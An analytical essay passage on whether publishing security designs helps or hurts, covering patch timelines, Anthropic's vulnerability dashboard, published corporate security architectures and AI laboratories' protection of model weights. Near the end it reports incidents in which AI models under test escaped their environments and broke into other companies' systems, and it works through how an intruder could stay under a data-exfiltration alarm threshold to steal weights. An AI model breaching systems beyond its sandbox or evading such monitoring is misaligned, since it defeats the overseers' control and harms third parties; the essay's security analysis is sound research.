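The Linux figures probably also understate how long users wait for a fix. Project Zero's 2026 list has a column for the date the first known user device received the fix. For both Microsoft flaws, this was the day Microsoft fixed them. For all five Linux flaws the date is unknown, because phone makers and others who build products on Linux still have to adopt the fix. Willis (2025), who leads the team, writes that this delay, which he calls the "upstream patch gap" (quoted in The Record), keeps flaws open significantly longer. If a phone maker needs 60 days to pass on a Linux fix that took 21 days to write, its customers wait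 81 days, about as long as Microsoft's did in 2019–2021.

The 90-day deadline seems to work. According to Google Project Zero, Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, with the deadline and a 14-day grace period in place, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

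There was no comparison group without a deadline, so vendors may have improved for other reasons. But Arora and colleagues' result and Microsoft's tendency to finish fixes close to day 90 also suggest that deadlines speed up repairs. Project Zero sets the same deadline for open and closed products, so it can pressure a closed-source vendor without access to the vendor's code.

### Fixes that attackers can read first

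Many open-source projects add a security patch to their public code before they test it and prepare a release, so attackers can read the fix before users receive it in a release.

In *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011), Barth, Li and colleagues measured the time between a security fix appearing in Firefox 3's public code and reaching users. They found that attackers could pick out security fixes from the roughly 39 changes made each day. People had assumed this would be hard, because only about one change every three days fixed a security flaw. But the description of a change often included the number of the bug it fixed. An attacker could look up that number in Mozilla's public bug tracker, and if the tracker refused access, the bug was almost certainly a security flaw. On 260 of the 300 days studied, this method would have revealed a security patch that users had not yet received.

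Attackers had already used the trick, and Mozilla had begun to disguise the descriptions. Barth and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary machine-learning program to rank changes without them, using clues such as each change's author, size and location in the code. The author was the most useful, because members of Mozilla's security group wrote many of the security patches. Over 229 days, someone who read the two top-ranked changes each day would have known about an unreleased fix for an extra 148 days. By comparison, the fastest four-fifths of users took an average of 3.4 days to install an update after Mozilla released it.

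Hiding more clues would not have solved the problem, because an attacker who read two changes a day at random would still have gained about 82 days. The study shows that finding the patch was easy, but it didn't test how hard it is to turn a patch into a working attack.

Barth and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes in a private copy of the code, visible only to trusted testers, until the day of release. This would keep the fixes secret for a few weeks, but fewer people would test each one, so more faulty patches might reach users. The project would also have to choose how many testers to trust, since a larger group finds more problems but is easier for an attacker to join.

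Ten years later the window was still open. Schoen was able to split the repair time for three browsers or browser engines because their code is public:

| | Flaws | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

Chrome, Firefox and WebKit, the engine in Apple's browser, are all open source, but WebKit took more than twice as long as Chrome to get fixes to users. Most of the difference came from the wait between a fix appearing in the public code and its release, when attackers could already read it. Mozilla now holds back Firefox security patches from the public code to shorten this wait, which partly follows the 2011 proposal.

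A quick public fix is better than a slow private one only if attackers rarely notice it before release. Herr and his co-authors estimated a yearly rediscovery rate of 15% to 20%. At that rate, somebody else has a 4% to 5% chance of finding a flaw during Microsoft's 83 days, and a 1% to 2% chance during Chrome's 30. If attackers spot more than about 3% of Chrome's security patches before release, they cancel out the benefit of the faster repair.

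Attackers who try can probably do much better than 3%. Even in 2011, a simple program could direct them to the right changes, and an AI system can now read all 39 changes each day. Google Project Zero considers a public source code patch usually equivalent to announcing the flaw, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix.

### Anthropic's dashboard

The largest current test of how fast open projects repair flaws comes from Anthropic, which used its models to search over 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals on a dashboard. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 organisations that first used Mythos Preview through that project also found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month.

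The dashboard changes, but Coopersmith (2026) posted its 22 May figures to a public mailing list the next day, under the title *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. He also noted that "disclosed" on the dashboard means somebody has reported the flaw privately to the maintainers. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
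| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

By November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws before review. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94%, to be real. Maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 reviewed findings. Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed. Some confirmed findings are also flaws that maintainers already know about.

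Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports to the maintainers without the independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. If 6% of these were false, as in the reviewed group, there would be about 190 false reports. The real number could be quite different, because the firms gave priority to findings that looked most serious rather than reviewing a random sample.

The 12% patched share understates how many of these flaws maintainers will eventually repair. More than two-thirds of the reports in the November total were added after 22 May, and some may have been only days old. Maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search the code for those patches. The total also includes reports that should never lead to a patch, such as false ones.

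But new reports can't explain all of it. By 2 November, every report in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share must be lower unless many patches went uncounted or many of the early reports were duplicates. Anthropic did remove some duplicates in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Still, even 39% is far below the 97% of flaws that makers fixed within Project Zero's deadline and grace period.

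Project Zero sent 376 reports in three years, mostly to large companies with paid security teams. Anthropic sent thousands in a few months, many to volunteers who were already overloaded. Overload also led several bounty programmes to close, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average probably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

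Companies that scan their own code seem to fix flaws faster. Anthropic reports that customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to customers being able to fix their own code without going through volunteers. It doesn't say how many flaws these customers found, so we can't calculate the share they repaired. Firefox is open source, and Mozilla fixed all 271 of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in it for release 150. Having paid staff ready to make repairs probably matters more than whether the code is open.

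### Checking findings that are still secret

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The same month, the Atlantic Council noted that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 entries. The Council suggested publishing combined figures on the types of flaw, the cost of finding them and maintainers' responses, which would not help anyone attack a particular program.

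Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. To let people check its claims later, it publishes a hash of each finding, a long number calculated from the text. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work out the text from the hash. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the earlier one. The text includes the original severity ratings, so Anthropic can't change them afterwards without people being able to tell.

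A hash whose text is still secret could stand for any text, and even a matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or when Anthropic found it. The dates come from the company's own records and, according to Anthropic, can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. An outsider needs a saved copy of the list to show that a hash existed on a given day.

Public records are better evidence. By November, Anthropic had counted 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub for its findings, though some flaws have both and some of the records are still private. The published ones include records of flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. They show that other organisations accepted at least some of the findings, but not why so many reports remain unpatched.

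### Why Microsoft's fixes are not a repair rate

Microsoft fixed more than 5,100 flaws in the first eleven months of 2026, about eight times as many as the 629 patches for open projects on Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard also shows how many flaws are still waiting to be fixed, but Microsoft doesn't publish that number, so the share it fixed is unknown. Microsoft would have fixed 85% of its known flaws if it knew of 6,000, but only about 13% if it knew of 40,000, which is hardly more than the open projects fixed.

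Anthropic quotes Microsoft as saying that its patch numbers will "continue trending larger for some time". This could mean that Microsoft has a long list of known flaws to work through, or that it expects to keep finding new ones.

A closed-source vendor has good reason to keep its list of unfixed flaws secret, as the theft from F5 showed. The total number of unfixed flaws would be much less useful to an attacker, and average repair times would be even less so. In 2022, Schoen asked all vendors to consider publishing such averages.

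## Companies that published their security architecture

A company can publish how its defences work without releasing source code or a list of its unfixed flaws. Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta have done this to some degree. In some cases outsiders got only a description, which they could criticise but not check. In others they could run the software, or the company hired experts to examine it. Readers can conclude less from a description alone, because a company may build a sound design badly or not follow it.

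### Google's BeyondCorp

Google started the BeyondCorp project after Chinese hackers got into its network and stole intellectual property, a Google manager told SiliconANGLE (2018). Like most companies, Google had treated its office network as safe. Employees elsewhere connected to it through a virtual private network (VPN). An intruder who got inside could easily reach much of the rest of the network.

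*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes Google's replacement for a network design that trusted people for being on the office network. Google's internal applications now sit behind a gateway on the public internet, and the gateway checks both the person and the device, wherever they connect from. In the paper's example, an engineer opens Google's code review tool. The laptop first presents a certificate, which Google issues only to machines in its inventory. The engineer then signs in with a password and a second factor, and gets a short-lived token. On every request, the gateway checks that the engineer belongs to the right group and that both the engineer and the laptop have a high enough trust level. The laptop's trust level can fall if it is missing recent updates.

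An attacker who reads Ward and Beyer's paper on BeyondCorp, Google's access system, learns that a stolen password won't be enough without control of an approved laptop. That helps with planning, but the attacker still has to get the laptop. The design follows Kerckhoffs's rule that only the keys need to stay secret. The paper also prints the real internet addresses of Google's code review tool and the gateway in front of it, which Google had already listed in public DNS, where anyone could look them up.

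*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a second paper about the project, openly describes its problems. Typing errors in the inventory could lock employees out, and Google discovered that services it thought it had shut down were still running. Some devices could not easily hold a certificate and needed exceptions. But the paper does not list the exceptions in force, and it gives only four examples of what a highly trusted laptop "might" need, although the system used dozens of pieces of information. A current list of exceptions would probably have helped an attacker more than the whole architecture did.

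Google also limits what the running system reveals. When BeyondCorp refuses access, employees and the help desk need to know why, but an intruder could use a full explanation to work out what to change. Saltonstall (2017) explains in *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* that Google had to balance the two. It was willing to tell everyone how the checks worked in general but was careful about what it said when a particular request failed.

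Outsiders could probe the gateway, but they could not see whether it covered every internal application or how Google calculated trust levels. The first paper also came out before Google had finished moving its staff to the new system. If a reader had found a basic mistake in the design, Google might have needed years to correct it, whereas a faulty line of code can often be patched in days.

Ward and Beyer wanted to encourage other companies to build similar systems, and the idea spread. The security company Duo used Google's papers in its guide *Moving Beyond the Perimeter*, F5 promoted the model in *Rethink your access strategy, think BeyondCorp*, and Google built a product on it. All three companies had something to sell, and we can't tell from this whether customers who adopted the model had fewer break-ins. Fewer break-ins would be a good reason to publish a design, even if publishing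 it did nothing for Google's own security.

### Google's infrastructure overview and a breach by telephone

Google announced a broader description of its defences in *How we secure our infrastructure* (2017). The June 2024 version of that description covers the data centres, which have laser-based intrusion detection, and the software inside them. Custom chips let Google recognise its own machines. Before a program can run on its main systems, an automated check confirms that the code has been reviewed. Employees must sign in with physical security keys, and some sensitive actions need a second person's approval.

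The overview does not specify which actions need approval or which signs of intrusion set off an alarm. Outsiders can test parts of Google's infrastructure from the internet, and Google pays those who report flaws, but they can't check how often engineers get around the two-person rule or whether data centre guards do their jobs.

Even the description can be hard to interpret. Ward and Beyer wrote that employees could work from any network, including a hotel's or a coffee shop's. In the 2024 overview, they connect "from expected networks and geographic locations". Google may have tightened its rules, but the 2014 system could already restrict access by location, so one of the documents may simplify them.

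In June 2025 intruders got into one of Google's accounts at Salesforce, a cloud service where companies store customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers phoned employees at many companies, pretended to be IT support, and talked them into approving a program that the attackers controlled, which could then copy the company's records. Google's investigators saw no case that involved a flaw in Salesforce itself. Google calls the activity against its own account "similar", and says the intruders took basic, largely public contact information about small and medium businesses before Google cut off their access.

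This kind of attack bypasses much of the protection that the published designs describe. A deceived employee can sign in properly from an approved laptop and then authorize the attackers' program. After that, the attackers may not need the laptop or the security key.

The BeyondCorp papers might have helped a caller sound convincing, because they describe how support staff deal with employees who can't get access. But the same attackers succeeded against several other companies, so they evidently didn't need special knowledge of Google.

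Two months later, other attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a sales tool made by Salesloft. They used these mainly to copy Salesforce data, but also to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, which Google provides to other organisations. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that Google was not a Drift customer and that nobody had compromised Google itself. The affected customers lost data through a supplier they had connected to their accounts, which could happen however well Google had designed its own defences.

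### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple gave outsiders much more to test. Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises that no one other than the user, not even its own staff, can read the data.

Apple published a detailed security guide, the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and a public log of its releases. A phone is designed to send data only to a server that can prove it is running software in the log. Without this check, Apple could give researchers one version and run another. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can check the log's consistency, start a release in a simulated server on a Mac, and modify or debug it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains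 that the company first gave these tools to outside auditors and selected researchers, then made them available to everyone.

Apple released source code for only some components, so researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs, which takes longer. They also can't use a simulated server to find a flaw in a physical chip or a mistake by data-centre staff.

To attract testers, Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who can run any code on the system with any privileges they choose, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. But the offer isn't evidence of what testers have found since. As with vulnerability counts, a small number of public findings would mean little unless outsiders also knew how hard people had looked and what Apple had fixed without disclosing it.

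Test results can also go out of date when the system changes. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would run part of the service on Google Cloud with NVIDIA. It had not used another company's data centres for the service before. Apple did not build these machines, so research on the original servers is less informative about them.

### Amazon's Nitro and a review of the design

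Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents virtual machines to customers, and several may share one physical server. The Nitro System is the hardware and software that keeps these virtual machines apart. AWS says it designed the system without any mechanism for its staff to reach customers' data (Global Security Mag, *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*).

A customer can test a virtual machine from the inside but can't inspect the server underneath to confirm that no such mechanism exists. AWS therefore hired the security firm NCC Group to review the architecture in late 2022, and *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) announced the results the following May. The reviewers supported AWS's claims, including that its employees cannot log in to the underlying server. AWS quotes the sentence in which NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design".

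Because of that wording, the review supports only the claim that Nitro would keep AWS staff out if built and run as described. A programmer could still have made a mistake in the code, and the review doesn't cover changes AWS has made since. Nitro also wouldn't protect a customer whose password had been stolen, because the intruder would look like the customer.

Reviews of this kind can be even narrower. When NCC Group (2024) examined how a Google storage service handled encryption keys, the reviewers worked from documents and did not read the source code. They also left some details out of the public report because Google wanted to protect its intellectual property. Readers of such a report have to trust the company's documents as well as the reviewers.

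### Meta's private AI processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. This makes AI summaries hard to offer, because the AI models run on Meta's servers and need the text of the messages. Meta's Private Processing system decrypts the messages only inside a protected part of a server that is meant to keep out everyone, including Meta. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised that researchers would be able to check these guarantees independently.

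NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains that Fastly passes on users' requests so that Meta does not see who sent them, and that Cloudflare keeps a log of the approved server software. The review took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. NCC Group judged the privacy protections strong but warned of critical dependencies.

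A second firm, Trail of Bits, examined the design, tested the infrastructure and read code. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), also covers Meta's fixes. The firm found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, in 12 weeks of work, according to its summary of the review. NCC Group's report lists 21, for a total of 49 according to heise online's *Writing Help*, though there would be fewer distinct flaws if the firms found some of the same ones.

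One of the eight concerned how a server proves what software it is running. The server's chip calculates and signs a fingerprint of the software, and the phone compares it with those of the approved versions. Trail of Bits found that the system did not guarantee that the proof was recent, so somebody might be able to pass off an old one as new. Another danger is that the fingerprint may not cover everything that affects the software, such as a setting, which somebody could then change without changing the fingerprint. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits writes that several of the flaws broke WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta has patched them all.

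This is the clearest case here of outsiders finding serious flaws that a company then fixed. But they were paid experts, much like the auditors of open-source code after Heartbleed, and they worked before the launch with access to private material. A company could hire the same experts and publish nothing. Letting them publish allowed other engineers to learn from Meta's mistakes and gave users some evidence that the checks had taken place.

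Google also paid NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, its similar service for phones. The firm examined the architecture and then certain components, according to its *Public Report* (2025). Google supplied documents and pointed the reviewers to relevant code. NCC Group (2025) called its coverage reasonable but noted limits for a few components, including the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The security site OffSeq reports that the reviewers nevertheless found a timing leak in that relay, which could in theory reveal who had sent a request. When an audit states its limits, readers can see which parts need more work.

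### Attacks that used a published design

No public account seems to link an attack to any of these documents. As with leaked source code, though, investigators who catch an intruder rarely learn what the intruder had read, so the lack of such accounts is only weak evidence that publishing the documents was safe.

Without that evidence, nobody can say how much time a published architecture saves an attacker. It probably helps most when the attacker has just broken in and needs to know where to go next. LastPass's intruder used stolen technical information in roughly this way. But that information described LastPass's particular systems, whereas Google and Apple chose what to publish and had time to remove anything they thought dangerous.

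### Why publishers may have better records

Companies with strong defences have more reason to publish their security architecture, and a company that knows its defences are weak probably won't. Companies that publish may therefore have fewer breaches even if publishing has no effect.

Suppose 100 companies have strong defences and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach per year, while another 100 have weak defences and a 20% chance each. Most of the companies with strong defences publish their designs, and few of the others do.

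| | Strong | Weak | Expected breaches in a year | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 80 | 10 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Did not publish | 20 | 90 | 19 | 17.3% |

The companies that published have well under half the breach rate of those that didn't, although publishing did not change any publisher's risk. Even if publishing had raised each publisher's risk by half, their breach rate would be 10%, still far below that of the other companies, so the harm could go unnoticed.

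Companies also choose what to publish and when. Google described BeyondCorp after it started replacing a network that had failed, and Meta's auditors did their work before the launch. AWS announced a review that had "affirmed our claims". If a review goes badly, the company that paid for it may be able to delay the report until it has fixed the problems, or never release it. Published reviews could therefore be more favorable than the average review, even if every reviewer is honest.

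Other biases could instead make publishing look harmful when it isn't, if these companies' breaches are compared with those of an ordinary company. The companies discussed here are among the most attractive targets in the world, face more skilled attackers than most businesses do, and have more customers and suppliers through whom something can go wrong.

As with source code, a fair test would have to choose at random which companies publish. A regulator could require every company in an industry to publish an overview, with a randomly chosen half publishing two years before the rest. Researchers could compare the two groups' serious breaches over those two years. With breach rates like those in the example, even a few hundred companies might be too few to detect a modest effect. The regulator would also have to make sure that companies reported their breaches.

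## What carries over to the security designs of AI laboratories

Most of the evidence on openness comes from programs that thousands of people run, and only one organisation runs an AI laboratory's defences. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, offered a way to tell how much such differences matter. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two slogans, "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships", and asks when each is right. His answer depends on how much a disclosure helps each side:

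| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Advocates of open source assume that attackers learn little from the code, that readers improve it, and that other users benefit from the fixes. An army, by contrast, knows who its defenders are, can brief them privately and can order them to act, so publishing its plans mostly helps the enemy. When a disclosure would help both attackers and defenders a lot, the owner has reason to tell only people it trusts.

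How much attackers learn also depends on how often they can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001, early draft) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but later ones walk around it unless the owner keeps digging new pits. A hidden camera stays useful for longer, because trespassers can pass it many times without learning it is there.

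The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, objected that people who look for flaws can run their own copy of a program as often as they like. Swire replied that they can't do this when the program runs on somebody else's system. Aitel thought web applications were one of very few such exceptions. A laboratory's internal network is another, so his objection, though strong for most software, is much weaker here.

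Swire ranks the effects only as high or low. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders will find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and will make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make. A laboratory can therefore use Swire's model to help compare disclosures, but not to calculate how dangerous any of them is.

### How a laboratory differs from shared software

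When OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed, every website that used the library could install the patch. Nobody else runs a laboratory's access system, so a reader who finds a flaw in it can only tell the laboratory. Johnston's *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* includes the number of organisations a flaw affects among the 18 factors in a scoring system he developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A high total favours publishing the flaw. On this factor, a flaw that affects one organisation gets 0 points, and one that affects more than 200 organisations gets the maximum of 200 points. Johnston's scores are subjective and he designed them for flaws in physical security, but the reasoning applies to computer systems too.

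Other laboratories can still copy a good design, as companies copied BeyondCorp. This copying benefits the public, but it makes the publisher safer only if the other laboratories share their improvements.

Outsiders usually aren't allowed to test a laboratory's network either, so they can criticise a published plan but can't check whether the staff follow it. Anderson's model can be applied to the code that enforces the plan. If staff test the code for T hours and outsiders never test it, even when they can read it, an attacker finds flaws at the rate K/(λT) when the code is secret and K/T when it is public. Publication therefore makes the attacker λ times as fast, without adding any testing by defenders to offset this.

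A laboratory's most valuable secret is its model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it has no such remedy for stolen weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), thieves could run a stolen model on their own machines without the company's monitoring and safeguards. Repairing the network afterwards protects only what the thieves have not yet taken.

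Hoepman and Jacobs's argument that openness improves security in the long run is weaker for AI laboratories, which may replace their models before publication makes them safer. Suppose that a laboratory has a 2% chance of losing its weights each year if it keeps its design secret. If it publishes, the chance is 6% in the first year and 1% in each later year, because readers help improve the design. The total chance over five years is about 10% either way, so publication reduces the risk only for models that the laboratory still needs to protect after five years.

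The most likely serious attacker is a state, which may learn the design even if the laboratory doesn't publish it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US laboratories. Outsiders can't verify that, but a state can recruit employees or break into suppliers, so a laboratory would be unwise to rely on its design staying secret. If a state already has the design, it learns nothing from publication, but publication may still help criminals who could not have stolen the design themselves.

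### Three layers of a security design

An owner can publish some parts of a security design without publishing others. The table applies Swire's test to a rule that two people must approve any access to model weights.

| Layer | Example | What attackers gain | What outsiders can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and architecture | The two-person rule | Usually little | Criticism, and use of the same idea elsewhere |
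| Implementation code | The program that enforces the rule | Possibly a lot, if flaws are hard to find from outside | Reports of flaws, if qualified people read it |
| Operational detail | Who can approve requests, and which exceptions exist | A lot, often at once | Very little unless they can examine the system |

Attackers can learn some of the architecture by trial and error. They can repeatedly send deceptive emails to employees, and OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* mentions one such campaign against the company's staff. Inside the network, each attempt risks exposing the intruder, so hiding the inner defences is more useful than hiding the outer ones.

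Even a general description gives attackers some help if it names products. An attacker who knows that a laboratory uses a particular program can install a copy and practise on it, as Aitel described. But when the program is open source or widely sold, honest researchers can study it too. The evidence from shared software applies directly to these components, and a fix protects everyone who uses them.

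Publishing the implementation code makes more sense if other organisations are likely to adopt it, because they would then have a reason to read it and send back fixes. If only one laboratory uses a program, outside readers would have as little reason to help as Gauntlet's customers did.

Operational detail can matter more than either. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an alarm goes off if more than 50 gigabytes leave the protected network in a day. An intruder who knows the limit can copy 49 gigabytes a day and finish in three weeks. One who doesn't know it might take 100 gigabytes on the first day and get caught, or take only 5 a day to be safe and need more than six months. Telling the public that a limit exists gives away much less than telling them the number.

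The laboratory can also change the number, which is like digging new pits. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, explains that keys make better secrets than designs partly because an owner can use different keys at different times and in different places. Many configuration settings can be varied in the same way, though a limit of 50 gigabytes is much easier to guess than a random key. Changing the architecture takes far longer, so its safety should not depend on secrecy.

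The thefts from LastPass and F5 show why lists of backups, staff access and unfixed flaws belong in the secret layer. The UK government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* similarly tells teams to leave internal addresses and security thresholds out of published code when they would help an attacker.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's first detailed proposals, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), gave only principles. They called for six measures, including hardware protections for AI chips, isolated networks and better data-centre security, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. The proposals were partly plans for technology that did not yet exist, so they revealed little about OpenAI's defences at the time.

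A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described the architecture of the company's research computers, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes, an open-source program for managing large groups of computers. The network blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. An internal program, AccessManager, handled requests for access, and more than one person had to approve access to model weights.

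OpenAI did not publish AccessManager's code, the list of approved destinations or the exceptions it allowed for research. It also wrote that it had "intentionally withheld" details of how it detects intruders. This fits Swire's distinction between the pit and the camera. An outside firm had tested the research environment by trying to break into it, but OpenAI gave neither the firm's name nor its results, so readers can't tell how well the defences did.

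Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, also covers architecture. It describes more than 100 new controls in general terms, including a two-person rule for access to weights and limits on how much data can leave protected systems. Many of these controls are common practice elsewhere, as the report points out, so attackers gained little by reading about them. Anthropic considered the data limits more unusual. It called its version of them preliminary and did not publish the thresholds.

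The report is most informative about which attackers the controls are not meant to stop, namely states that specifically target Anthropic and insiders who can get to the weights. Customers and regulators need to know this to judge the company's claims. The controls are meant to stop criminals, most hackers and employees without access to the weights. Most of these attackers might not learn the design by themselves, so keeping the details secret could still help.

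Anthropic says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its first set of ASL-3 controls. It doesn't say what the improvements were, but this is evidence that outsiders can improve a laboratory's design. The company chose these experts, however, and they did this work before the public could read the report. There seems to be no public account of an ordinary reader of any of these documents finding a flaw, or of an attack being traced to the documents.

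After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI said in a newer statement that it was raising security standards where it trains and tests models. It reported high costs and delays to its research, and a pause in some work that let models run code. The statement again discloses principles and general measures, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the new controls work.

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI give some idea of which layer fails in practice. At both companies, models under test reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, and neither company at first blamed the architecture. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, which the company blamed on a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).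 OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Once the details were public, an outside expert questioned OpenAI's design. In The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI argues that the isolated models didn't need access to a caching proxy, a server that fetches files and keeps copies. Somebody might have raised this earlier if OpenAI had published a detailed plan of the test environment, although such weaknesses are easier to see after an incident. OpenAI's general description from 2024 would not have been enough, because it didn't list the allowed connections. No architecture document would have revealed Anthropic's configuration error.

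### Publication, secrecy or chosen reviewers

Supporters of full publication can point to InterBase, where outsiders found a backdoor only after Borland published the code. Vendors also repair flaws faster under public pressure, so a laboratory that ignores private criticism might respond to public criticism. Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows that a company can let outsiders test parts of a design on their own machines without giving them access to its live systems.

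Swire's early draft adds that organisations with monopoly power, and those that face no market test, tend to keep more secret than is good for society. Laboratories also have competitors, and *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent. A laboratory may want to hide a clever chip design from rivals even if publishing it would make nobody less safe, and it should not present that wish as a security reason.

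But publication helps only if readers have the skill, the time and a reason to look for flaws, and Heartbleed showed that even people who depend on the code may not look. A laboratory that published everything would immediately give attackers its code and settings, and might get no help in return.

The case for secrecy is stronger for a laboratory than for a widely used program. The laboratory's systems are hosted, so attackers can't study their own copies, and it can order its staff to install a fix. The 2004 leak of Windows source code exposed a flaw within days. If secrecy delayed an attacker by that long, the laboratory could have time to notice the intrusion before the weights are stolen. But secrecy may not delay a state at all if it has an agent on the laboratory's staff.

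A laboratory that keeps its design secret from everyone outside also has to find its own mistakes, as Juniper had to find its intruder's changes. The laboratory has no independent check on whether the design is secure.

Showing the design to chosen reviewers fits Swire's information-sharing case, since the details would help both attackers and defenders a lot. Meta's paid reviewers found serious flaws in its private AI system before launch. Research on Chromium and on curl's bounty programme also suggests that a few experienced people find more than a large group without security experience. Chosen reviewers can also examine code and settings that would be dangerous to publish, and check whether staff follow the design.

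Outside reviewers' findings depend on what the company lets them examine. Reviewers can miss flaws in the parts they see, as TrueCrypt's auditors did, and they cannot vouch for the parts they don't. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the July incident, OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not ask them to cover the earlier period, although by its own account the behaviour behind the incident had emerged more than two months before, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports.

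Each reviewer could also leak the design or get hacked. If each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, one reviewer adds little risk, but the chance that at least one of 20 exposes it is 18%. A laboratory can reduce this risk by letting reviewers read the most sensitive material only on its premises and by giving each of them only one part of the design, though someone still has to look at how the parts fit together.

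The public then has to trust reviewers whom the laboratory chose and probably paid. A laboratory could make them easier to trust by letting them publish their scope, methods and the number of serious flaws still open, without giving details of the flaws. Anthropic has promised something similar. Under its 2026 policy, it publishes regular risk reports with parts removed for legal and security reasons, and outside experts review them publicly under certain conditions, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. How much this reassures the public will depend on whether the reviewers can see the removed parts and are free to say that Anthropic removed too much.
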